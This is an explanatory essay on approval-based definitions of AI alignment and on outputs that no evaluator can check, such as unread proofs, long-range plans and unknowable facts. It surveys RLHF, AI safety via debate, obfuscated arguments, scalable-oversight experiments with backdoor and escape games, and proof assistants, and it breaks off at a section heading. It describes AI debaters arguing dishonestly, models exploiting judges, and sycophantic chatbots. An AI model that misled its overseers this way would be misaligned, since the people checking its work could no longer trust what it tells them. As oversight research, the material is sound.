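# AI outputs that no evaluator can judge, and what approval-based definitions of alignment say about them

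## What approval-based definitions say, and which outputs they leave undecided

AI alignment is the field of research concerned with getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Researchers in the field need some account of what an aligned system is, and such accounts are hard to write, because nobody has a formula for a fair loan decision or a helpful answer. One family of accounts avoids the formula by pointing to a judge. On an approval-based definition, a system is aligned if and only if a named evaluator approves of its outputs, or would approve of them. The evaluator can be a person, a group or a procedure. All such definitions share one schema:

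*Output o is acceptable if and only if evaluator E, in conditions C, approves of o.*

C covers the time, tools, information and help that E has while judging. If C describes the circumstances in which E really does judge, the definition refers to actual verdicts. Often, though, C describes circumstances that may never come about, so the verdicts are hypothetical. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives a one-line example of the hypothetical kind, written from the machine's point of view: "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it." Here E is the designers, and C is that they understand what the machine is doing. According to the same paper, designers will at some point no longer have that understanding, because the system will be too intelligent for them to tell good service from deception.

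An output is checkable if E can establish whether it is correct with the time, tools and help that C allows. The schema gives an answer for checkable outputs, and someone can find out what it is. It is much less clear what the schema implies about outputs that no actual evaluator can check, or whether it implies anything about them.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2014 that designers build agents around approval directly. His essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

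$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,r_H(a)\,]$$

Here $r_H(a)$ is Hugh's hypothetical rating of action $a$, a number between 0 and 1, and the expectation is taken over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would answer. A goal-directed agent would instead pick the action that best served a goal of its own.

Hugh does almost none of this rating in real life. Christiano lets the hypothetical Hugh use powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time. But Christiano is more comfortable with a modest version, in which Hugh understands the situation and has a few hours to answer, because a Hugh who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities.

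Christiano acknowledges that Arthur, the agent, can make decisions only as good as the less capable of him and Hugh, the overseer, could make, because he acts only on what looks good to both. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when they aren't. To address this, Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer and the agent together, in small steps.

More important here, the rule always gives an answer. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. Christiano would have Hugh mark down risky behaviour, or rate each action by how good or bad its outcome would be, so far as he knows. If Hugh didn't know whether the bridge would collapse, Arthur could still compute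 an expected rating, but the ratings he averaged would be guesses.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Their agent learns only from the immediate reward for each step and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will prove later, never from how things turned out. They acknowledge that the agent may not learn good steps whose value the overseer can't foresee, and give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. In terms of the schema, E stayed the same, but the verdict reversed when C changed from "during the game" to "after it".

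A working Arthur would also need far more ratings than any Hugh could supply. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates that it would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, so the system must use a learned substitute for its supervisor. Following Abram Demski, he worries that the substitute may diverge from the person it imitates, and that a plan may use concepts the person has never met. He gives the made-up example of a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", which an imitation of the current supervisor would not help to rate.

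### Learning approval from human feedback

Learned substitutes for a human judge are already routine. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots without showing them the score. An agent acted, and people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. If $\hat r$ is the reward it assigns to each moment, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

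$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp \sum_{1} \hat r}{\exp \sum_{1} \hat r + \exp \sum_{2} \hat r}$$

with the sums running over the moments of each clip. The agent then learned to maximise $\hat r$, while new comparisons kept arriving. Developers now align large language models by a descendant of this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with written answers in place of clips.

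The contractors in the 2017 experiments typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The network extrapolated the reward for the rest.

Someone can use RLHF and still hold that alignment consists in something other than good ratings. The approval-based schema applies once they treat the rating itself as the standard of success. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define the aim as behaviour that accords with the user's intentions, and treat the reward model as a way of learning those intentions. They also expected the method to reach domains too complex for people to evaluate directly, and proposed that already trained agents help the user judge outputs there.

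### Three outputs out of reach

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Lean's developers ran the check and declared full confidence in the proof. No human-readable account of the argument exists yet, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Reading the code at a minute a line, eight hours a day with no days off, would take one person about 97 years. The first running example is a proof like this one, too long for anyone to read.

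An output can also be too difficult for evaluators to judge, even if it is not too large. According to *Beweisprüfer und KI*, in the German science magazine Spektrum, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked specialists in computer-checked mathematics to verify one of his proofs in 2020 because no other human knew the area well enough to vouch for it. More such cases may follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that a search found no principled argument that AI capability will stop improving once it matches that of the most capable humans.

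Next, suppose an AI system gives a coastal city a plan for which districts to defend against the sea over the coming thirty years, which to give up, and how to pay for it. Engineers can check the cost of a sea wall, and accountants can check the interest on the bonds. But whether the plan is good depends on storms, elections and migration over those thirty years, so no one can judge that now, when the city has to decide.

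The last example is a claim about the past. Someone asks a system about a sailor who drowned alone in 1740, and it answers that he sang before he went under. Nobody was there to hear him, and no record or physical trace survives, so evaluators have no access to what happened. More readers or a faster computer would help them judge the proof, and waiting would help them judge the plan, but none of these would help them judge this claim.

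### Disapproval, false approval, a shrug, and no fact at all

If a referee rejects a long proof because she found a broken step, she disapproves of it, and the schema clearly classes it as unacceptable.

Now suppose the step is wrong and the referee misses it. She approves, and this is false approval, meaning approval of an output that is in fact wrong or harmful. False approval is an error, but people often confuse it with a gap, which is a case where the definition yields neither approval nor disapproval. Here the schema does yield a verdict, "acceptable", but it conflicts with ground truth, which is what is true of the output regardless of what any evaluator thinks. Training on human feedback can encourage false approval, for instance when a chatbot learns to tell users what they want to hear. When baffled experts reject a brilliant move, they make the same sort of error in the other direction.

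The referee may also put the proof down and say that she cannot tell. Such a shrug is a perfectly definite response, and anyone in the room could report it. What it does to the definition depends on how strictly one reads "if and only if". On the strict reading whatever lacks approval is unacceptable, so a sound proof that nobody can follow fares no better than a proof with a known hole in it. Someone who finds this too harsh must give the shrug a place of its own, and then the definition does have a gap. (A shrug is not a tie, either. A judge who calls two answers equally good has compared them.)

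Finally, suppose C requires the referee to read all 17 million lines, which would take her 97 years. Her conclusion would depend on how she comes to live that long, whether her memory and patience hold up, and whom she talks to along the way, and the definition specifies none of this. If different ways of filling in these details lead to different verdicts, there may be no fact about what she would conclude. The sailor's case is worse, because giving him a witness would change the event itself, since he would no longer have been alone.

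In this last case, there is no fact of the matter, so it is not true that she would approve, that she would disapprove, or that she would be indifferent. The case is easy to mistake for disapproval because "it is not true that she would approve" sounds like "she would not approve". But if $C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} A$ means "if C held, E would approve", then $\neg(C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} A)$ does not entail $C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg A$.

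### Verdicts without grounds

Evaluators mostly give a rating even when they cannot judge an output. The University of Cincinnati (2019), in a notice headed *Vanity Fair*, describes how George Bishop, a political scientist there, asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up, should be repealed. A third of them gave a firm opinion. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) reports an experiment that varied the form of the question on three invented issues. It attributes the opinions largely to pressure to answer, which came from the wording and from how the survey handled "don't know". So how often evaluators say they cannot judge an output depends partly on the design of the rating form.

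The forms used to collect feedback on AI outputs do little to invite evaluators to say that they can't judge. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a "can't tell" button, but they left those comparisons out of the data and asked the people judging Atari clips to use the button as little as possible. This makes sense as engineering, because a "can't tell" answer carries no information about which clip is better. But the reward model still assigns those clips a value, and nothing in the training data marks them as clips that someone could not judge. Many later datasets don't have such a button at all; *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes the option of preferring neither answer as uncommon in human preference data.

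Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings in current use are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who hold no opinion. For example, a rater without the relevant training may have to judge how harmful a technical text about nuclear reactors is. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency doesn't prove ignorance, since people also waver on questions they understand well, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Their recommendation to offer an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option still makes sense, because if a form forces a rating from someone with no view, no later analysis can recover the missing view.

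A fluent justification is poor evidence that a rater had grounds for a verdict, so asking raters for reasons and discarding the verdicts that have none may not remove the groundless ones. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty participants each chose the better of two AI answers and then justified the choice on a separate page. In four trials per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. Some defended the answer they had rejected, and one praised a text with plain factual errors as "specific and accurate". The study is small, 40% of the participants showed some awareness that something was off, and participants could probably have judged most of the answers if they had taken care. It is evidence about how loosely people's reasons are connected to their verdicts, but much weaker evidence about what people do when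 they have no grounds at all.

A gap in the definition therefore rarely shows up as a blank in the data. It shows up as a seven out of ten.

### Three possible answers

An approval-based definition may imply nothing about an output that no evaluator can judge. On this reading, the definition covers only outputs on which E gives or would give a verdict, so the unread proof, the thirty-year plan and the sailor's song are neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Anyone who takes this view needs a separate rule for what a system should do with such outputs.

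Alternatively, the definition could extrapolate to the remaining cases from E's verdicts on checkable ones, perhaps together with facts about how E would judge in better conditions. The long proof is then acceptable if it resembles the short proofs E approves in the respects that matter. A reward model does something like this mechanically, returning a number for any input. This view needs an account of which respects matter, because E's past verdicts are consistent with more than one way of judging new cases.

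Alternatively, the definition could make acceptability depend on ground truth. The proof is acceptable if it is valid, the plan if it would turn out well, and the claim that the sailor sang if he did sing. Approval is then evidence of acceptability, where evidence is available. A defender of this answer has to explain what "if and only if E approves" still means, and has to hold that there is a fact about whether the sailor sang, even though nobody will ever learn it.

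The choice makes no difference for most everyday outputs, but it does for a proof that no person or machine has checked. Suppose the proof looks just like good proofs but has a mistake in line nine million that nobody will ever find. If the definition doesn't cover such outputs, the proof is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. If we judge it by its resemblance to good proofs, it is acceptable. If we judge it by what a reader who would have caught the mistake would approve, or by ground truth, it is unacceptable.

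## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

The three answers differ only on outputs that the evaluator can't check, so how much the choice among them matters depends on how many such outputs there are. One reason to expect few is that checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it. A referee can read in two days a paper that took its author a year, and people who couldn't write a spreadsheet program can tell whether one works for them. If this held in general, evaluators could be far less capable than AI systems and still judge what the systems produce.

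### P, NP and a program that halts

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Take the formula

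$$(a \lor b) \land (\neg a \lor c) \land (\neg b \lor \neg c)$$

and ask whether some way of setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to true or false makes the whole formula true. Someone who answers "yes: $a$ true, $b$ false, $c$ true" has supplied a witness, and checking it takes one look at each bracket. The first holds because $a$ is true, the second because $c$ is true, and the third because $b$ is false. Finding such an assignment is easy here, since there are only eight to try. With 300 variables there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula of that size, but checking a proposed assignment still takes a single pass.

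Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The easy check applies only when a system proposes a solution. If it reports that no assignment satisfies a logical formula, there is no known way to give a short proof of this in general, and the checker may have to search the possible assignments herself.

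NP is also a selected set of problems, since by definition it contains only those whose "yes" answers are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore mean that checking is easier than solving for some of these problems, but it would not show this for problems outside NP. The standard counterexample to the claim that checking is always easier is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. A single line that prints "hello" is enough, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

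Alignment researchers disagree about how much this matters. Those who think it matters little point out that an evaluator only has to judge the program in front of her, not every possible program. If she can't tell whether it halts, she can reject it and ask for one that plainly does. But whoever wrote the program may want to fool her, and will then look for one that seems to halt but doesn't. Ordinary checking works partly because nobody expects it to catch everything. Referees and auditors are worth employing even though they miss some errors and fraud.

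Defenders of checking reply that finding a hidden flaw is hard, but confirming one someone else has found is usually easy. A person who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. So the evaluator could have a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's work. Sceptics answer that juries often fail to see which of two lawyers has the better argument, and that people would rarely notice a flaw too subtle for them to follow even after an explanation. The defenders have some evidence from contests for writing deceptive code, where laypeople tend to see the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out. But human programmers invented those tricks, and a stronger AI system might find worse ones.

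Asking for an output that is easier to check is good practice, but it leaves the original output unjudged. Some outputs also have no version that is easier to check. A system can rewrite a tangled program to make it clearer, but no rewording would make it easier to confirm that the drowned sailor sang.

### Questioning a stronger party

A weak checker can verify some claims without a witness by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a man she doesn't trust says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but if they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million. After twenty correct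 answers, she has good grounds for believing that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself, provided that he can't see the coin.

This kind of questioning is called an interactive proof. Adi Shamir showed around 1990 that interactive proofs let a polynomial-time checker decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. But Shamir's method requires turning the disputed claim into equations between polynomials, and nobody knows how to do that for a claim such as "this loan decision is fair".

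Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a version that a human judge could use. Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each system is trained only to win. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, proposes Alaska while the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument that ends at something she can settle, rather than every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

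To see how much this adds, replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and let $q$ be the question. If $H$ answers alone, it can decide problems in P. If one system supplies a witness $x$ and $H$ checks it, the pair can decide "is there an $x$ such that $H(q,x)$ accepts?", which covers NP. An opponent who may reply with any $y$ takes this one level higher, because $x$ now has to survive every reply. With a polynomial number of turns the question becomes

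$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

and Irving and colleagues point out that formulas of this kind cover exactly PSPACE.

One of their examples is counting primes, which can be shown with a small case. There are six primes up to 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks her to split the range, and she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the count for 9 to 12. She splits that into one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12, and he disputes the count for 9 to 10. Asked which of those two numbers is prime, Alice says 9, and the judge works out that 9 is 3 × 3. The judge only had to do some addition and test one number. For the primes up to $2^{100}$, the judge would follow a hundred splits instead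 of four, and still test only one number.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who never errs. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when real people judge. In their own small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any.

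That last condition matters a great deal for outputs that no evaluator can judge. Two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever sees it. A debate about the sailor could cover his habits and the weather that night, but it would never reach a checkable statement that settled whether he sang. A debate about the thirty-year coastal plan might narrow to how many severe storms will arrive in the 2040s, which the judge couldn't yet check. Debate makes more outputs checkable when the obstacle is the size of the argument, but not when the judge lacks a fact on which the argument depends.

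Where size is the obstacle, the judge may need to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or names one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed step and its two inputs, and ignores everything else. For a computation by a circuit of $s$ logic gates, this takes at most

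$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For 17 million gates, as many as the Riemann proof has lines, it comes to about 27 bits. The judge can get away with this only because Bob has found the bad step.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A debater often can't point out the error in an opponent's false argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates, many about physics problems, in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found ways to block several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters from making a vague statement and choosing its meaning later, they used cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater who doesn't know the rest of the debate. But they found no remedy for what they named obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few wrong steps, where both sides know that the conclusion is false but neither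 knows which steps are wrong.

The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats the process with another sub-claim. After ten rounds, a false answer rests on about five false sub-claims, and she doesn't know which five they are.

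Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false. If she could reliably tell which, she could find a factor by repeating the process on smaller and smaller ranges, but nobody knows how to factor such numbers in a reasonable time. So she picks a range more or less at random, the judge finds no factor there, and she fails to refute the false claim.

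The researchers think a judge could learn to spot this particular trick, since a real proof that a number is composite looks quite different. They found no such difference in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and depended on every step. If one step in a million-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks a thousand steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The report gives examples without success rates, so it shows that people can build such arguments but not how often trained AI systems would.

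The PSPACE result depends on debaters who can find any flaw. According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness. Debate then adds little to what a single system could establish by giving the judge a witness to check.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered a first repair, a protocol in which the honest side can win with limited computing power. But it requires a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid this requirement, so in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* they changed Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability of being true, rather than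 find the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses if she is wrong. Each round splits the sub-claim chosen in the previous one, and a human judges the final sub-claim directly.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among ten and can't find it herself. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. She will most likely choose a true one, where he is off by 0.1. If she hides a flaw again in the next round, his error there is about 0.01, so she can't benefit from a flaw she can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce good enough probabilities with moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as the number of sub-claims per round, $q$, stays small. The bound on the computation he needs grows with $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion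 when a claim is split into ten parts.

Bob can now win unfairly by expressing slight doubt about every part of a sound argument. The proof that honest provers win therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are.

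Long proofs do badly by this measure. If each half of a proof has a chance $\epsilon$ of error, the whole can fail with a chance of $2\epsilon$, so $\rho = 2$ at every split. With $d$ rounds of splitting, the systems need on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before training gives them a useful signal. A proof of $T$ steps needs $\log_2 T$ rounds, so if one wrong step invalidates the proof, the protocol needs about $2^{\log_2 T} = T$ debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical sub-claims to formal proof checkers and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

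The protocol rejects sound arguments for which Alice can find no stable form. An approval-based definition whose evaluator used it would count those outputs as unacceptable, even if both debaters knew that they were right. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each one. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who are now among the authors found and corrected it for the revision of July 2026.)

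### How weaker judges do in practice

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with a guard and an adversary. Depending on the game, the guard judges a debate, looks for a backdoor in a program, identifies the killer in the party game Mafia, or keeps a simulated AI from escaping. The researchers used the win rates to fit each model's skill in each role against its general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger side wins ten games out of eleven.

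Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points if it could proceed in stages, with weak models vetting somewhat stronger ones, which then vet still stronger ones. The estimates were 9.4% for the escape game, 10.0% for backdoors, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. More encouragingly, stronger judges judged debates better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. With backdoors, the attackers gained more from general ability than the overseers did. All four percentages come from fitted curves, with models that had been told to deceive, and the researchers assumed that the two debaters never collude.

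People have done somewhat better. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 participants, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In another 448, a single copy acted as an adviser, arguing for a side that was right half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. When participants started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Debate had a clear advantage for participants with mainstream views, but its 4.7-point advantage for sceptics could be due to chance.

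*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with stronger debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments before judges who weren't experts. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. Pooling several judges by weighted voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real gains, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time when choosing between two options is still a poor foundation for a definition of alignment.

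AI judges are cheaper, but their results were mixed. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just misses the usual threshold for significance. Carro and colleagues also let AI judges deliberate in panels. When every panel member was the same model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite happened in more varied panels. The team also cites 2026 work by other groups in which training with debate improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

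All of these experiments needed an answer key to measure how often the judges were right. The questions were hard for the judges, but someone could check them. Anyone who expects the same gains on questions that nobody can check is making a further assumption.

Debate also assumes that truth has some advantage in an argument, and AI systems are now very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In a test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising charity donations.

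This is a serious threat to a judge who hears only one side. The implications are less clear for debate, where the other side is just as persuasive. They depend on whether persuasive skill helps liars more than it helps honest debaters, which these experiments didn't test. The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A word limit might therefore reduce that advantage. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stay within 100 words per turn.

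### Partial knowledge and faulty tests

Sometimes no single expert can say which answer is right, but each can say that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements. Each question has $K$ possible answers and an expert for each answer. The researchers send the question to one expert at random, who confirms or rules out the answer she covers.

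Consider the questions where the expert ruled her option out. A system that gives the right answer always avoids that option. A system that gives a wrong answer avoids it with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$. So if the system's true accuracy is $A$, it avoids the excluded option with probability

$$p = \frac{A + K - 2}{K - 1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad A = (K-1)\,p - (K-2).$$

With four options, a system that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 70\%$. This estimate is noisier than one based on known answers, and at 70% accuracy it takes nearly four exclusions to match the precision of one known answer.

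This is a verdict on the system as a whole. The expert who saw a given diagnosis usually still cannot tell whether it is right, even though everyone now knows that about 70% of the diagnoses are. The result also depends on whom the definition names as the evaluator. No single specialist can check the diagnosis, but a panel of all $K$ can, by elimination, if the right answer is on the list and every specialist is reliable about her own field.

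Many developers prefer to have a program do the checking, but programs make mistakes too. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real software faults to fix and runs tests to decide whether each fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The sample was far from random, but those faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. The tests ran as written, but their writers had not allowed for correct solutions they hadn't thought of, and a faster computer would not have fixed that.

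An answer can be hard to check because the checker lacks a specification (a clear statement of what counts as correct), computation, expertise, time, or access to facts, and the remedies differ. Debate can reduce the computation and expertise the checker needs, but it can't recover a lost fact, and people still have to decide what makes a coastal plan good.

| Kind of output | Specification | Computation | Expertise | Time | Access to facts |
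|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assignment that satisfies a formula | Exact | Very little | Almost none | Seconds | None needed |
| A claim that no assignment satisfies it | Exact | Possibly exponential | Almost none | Possibly longer than anyone has | None needed |
| A claim that a given program halts | Exact | No method works for every program | Helps with some programs | Unbounded in general | The program itself |
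| A long proof written for people | Exact in principle | Little | Sometimes only a few people have it | Months to lifetimes of reading | None beyond the proof and the results it cites |
| A repair to a piece of software | Often incomplete | Little, to run the tests | Programmers who know the code | Hours, or longer for rare faults | How people use the software |
| A diagnosis that spans several specialisms | Fairly clear | Little | More than one doctor has | Days, while results come in | The patient's symptoms and tests |
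| A thirty-year plan for a coastal city | Disputed | Heavy simulation | Engineering, finance and climate science | Thirty years | Storms, elections and migration still to come |
| A claim that a sailor sang before he drowned in 1740 | Clear | None would help | None would help | Waiting doesn't help | Gone for good |

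## Proofs that a machine has checked and no one has read

A long proof written for people can take a lifetime to read. If its author writes it in a formal language instead, a computer can check every step, often within hours. A formal proof is a certificate, an object that lets a simple procedure confirm a claim without deriving it from scratch. It does the same job as the witness for an NP problem. Certification means running the procedure and getting a "yes".

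People can certify a theorem without understanding its proof. Understanding a proof means seeing why the theorem holds, well enough to explain it to a colleague or adapt the idea to a related problem. Mathematicians also often approve of proofs they have neither certified nor fully understood. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, believes that no human, living or dead, knows every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Vice's *Um teórico de números teme que toda a matemática já publicada esteja errada*, he thinks mathematicians accept it anyway because senior experts vouch for it.

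### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians faced this problem long before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer work through them. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this was a new kind of proof because it was not surveyable, meaning that a person could not go through the whole argument and be convinced by it. Mathematicians had to rely on the computer for part of the argument, so he concluded that their belief in the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence about the machine. Critics replied that human referees make mistakes too, so belief in any long proof rests partly on evidence about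 who checked it and how well.

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, in 1998. Part of the proof involved checking 23,000 inequalities by computer, according to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't vouch for all of the calculations. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the whole proof in a formal language. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2004.

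After each formal proof, people had to trust only one fairly small program instead of thousands of calculations, but the argument was no easier to survey.

### How a proof assistant works

That program is part of a proof assistant, software that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the proof assistant used for the Riemann Hypothesis, a user writes a statement and then a proof term, which is an expression that builds a proof of the statement out of simpler proofs. Here is a complete example:

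```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement, just before the `:=`, is that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The proof term after the `:=` takes a proof `h` of "A and B" and pairs its second half, which proves B, with its first half, which proves A, in that order. A small program called the kernel works out what the term proves and compares the result with the statement. If `h.1` came first, the kernel would reject the theorem, because there would be a proof of A where the statement requires a proof of B.

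Long proof terms are usually written by other programs, which don't need to be reliable because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) conclude in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that AI output therefore cannot compromise the soundness of their proofs.

Proofs also need axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. One makes statements that imply each other equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat equivalent objects as the same. Users can add their own axioms, including false ones, or skip a step by writing `sorry` in its place. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells authors to run a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on. If the list includes anything beyond the standard three, the proof isn't finished.

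### Four questions about 17 million lines

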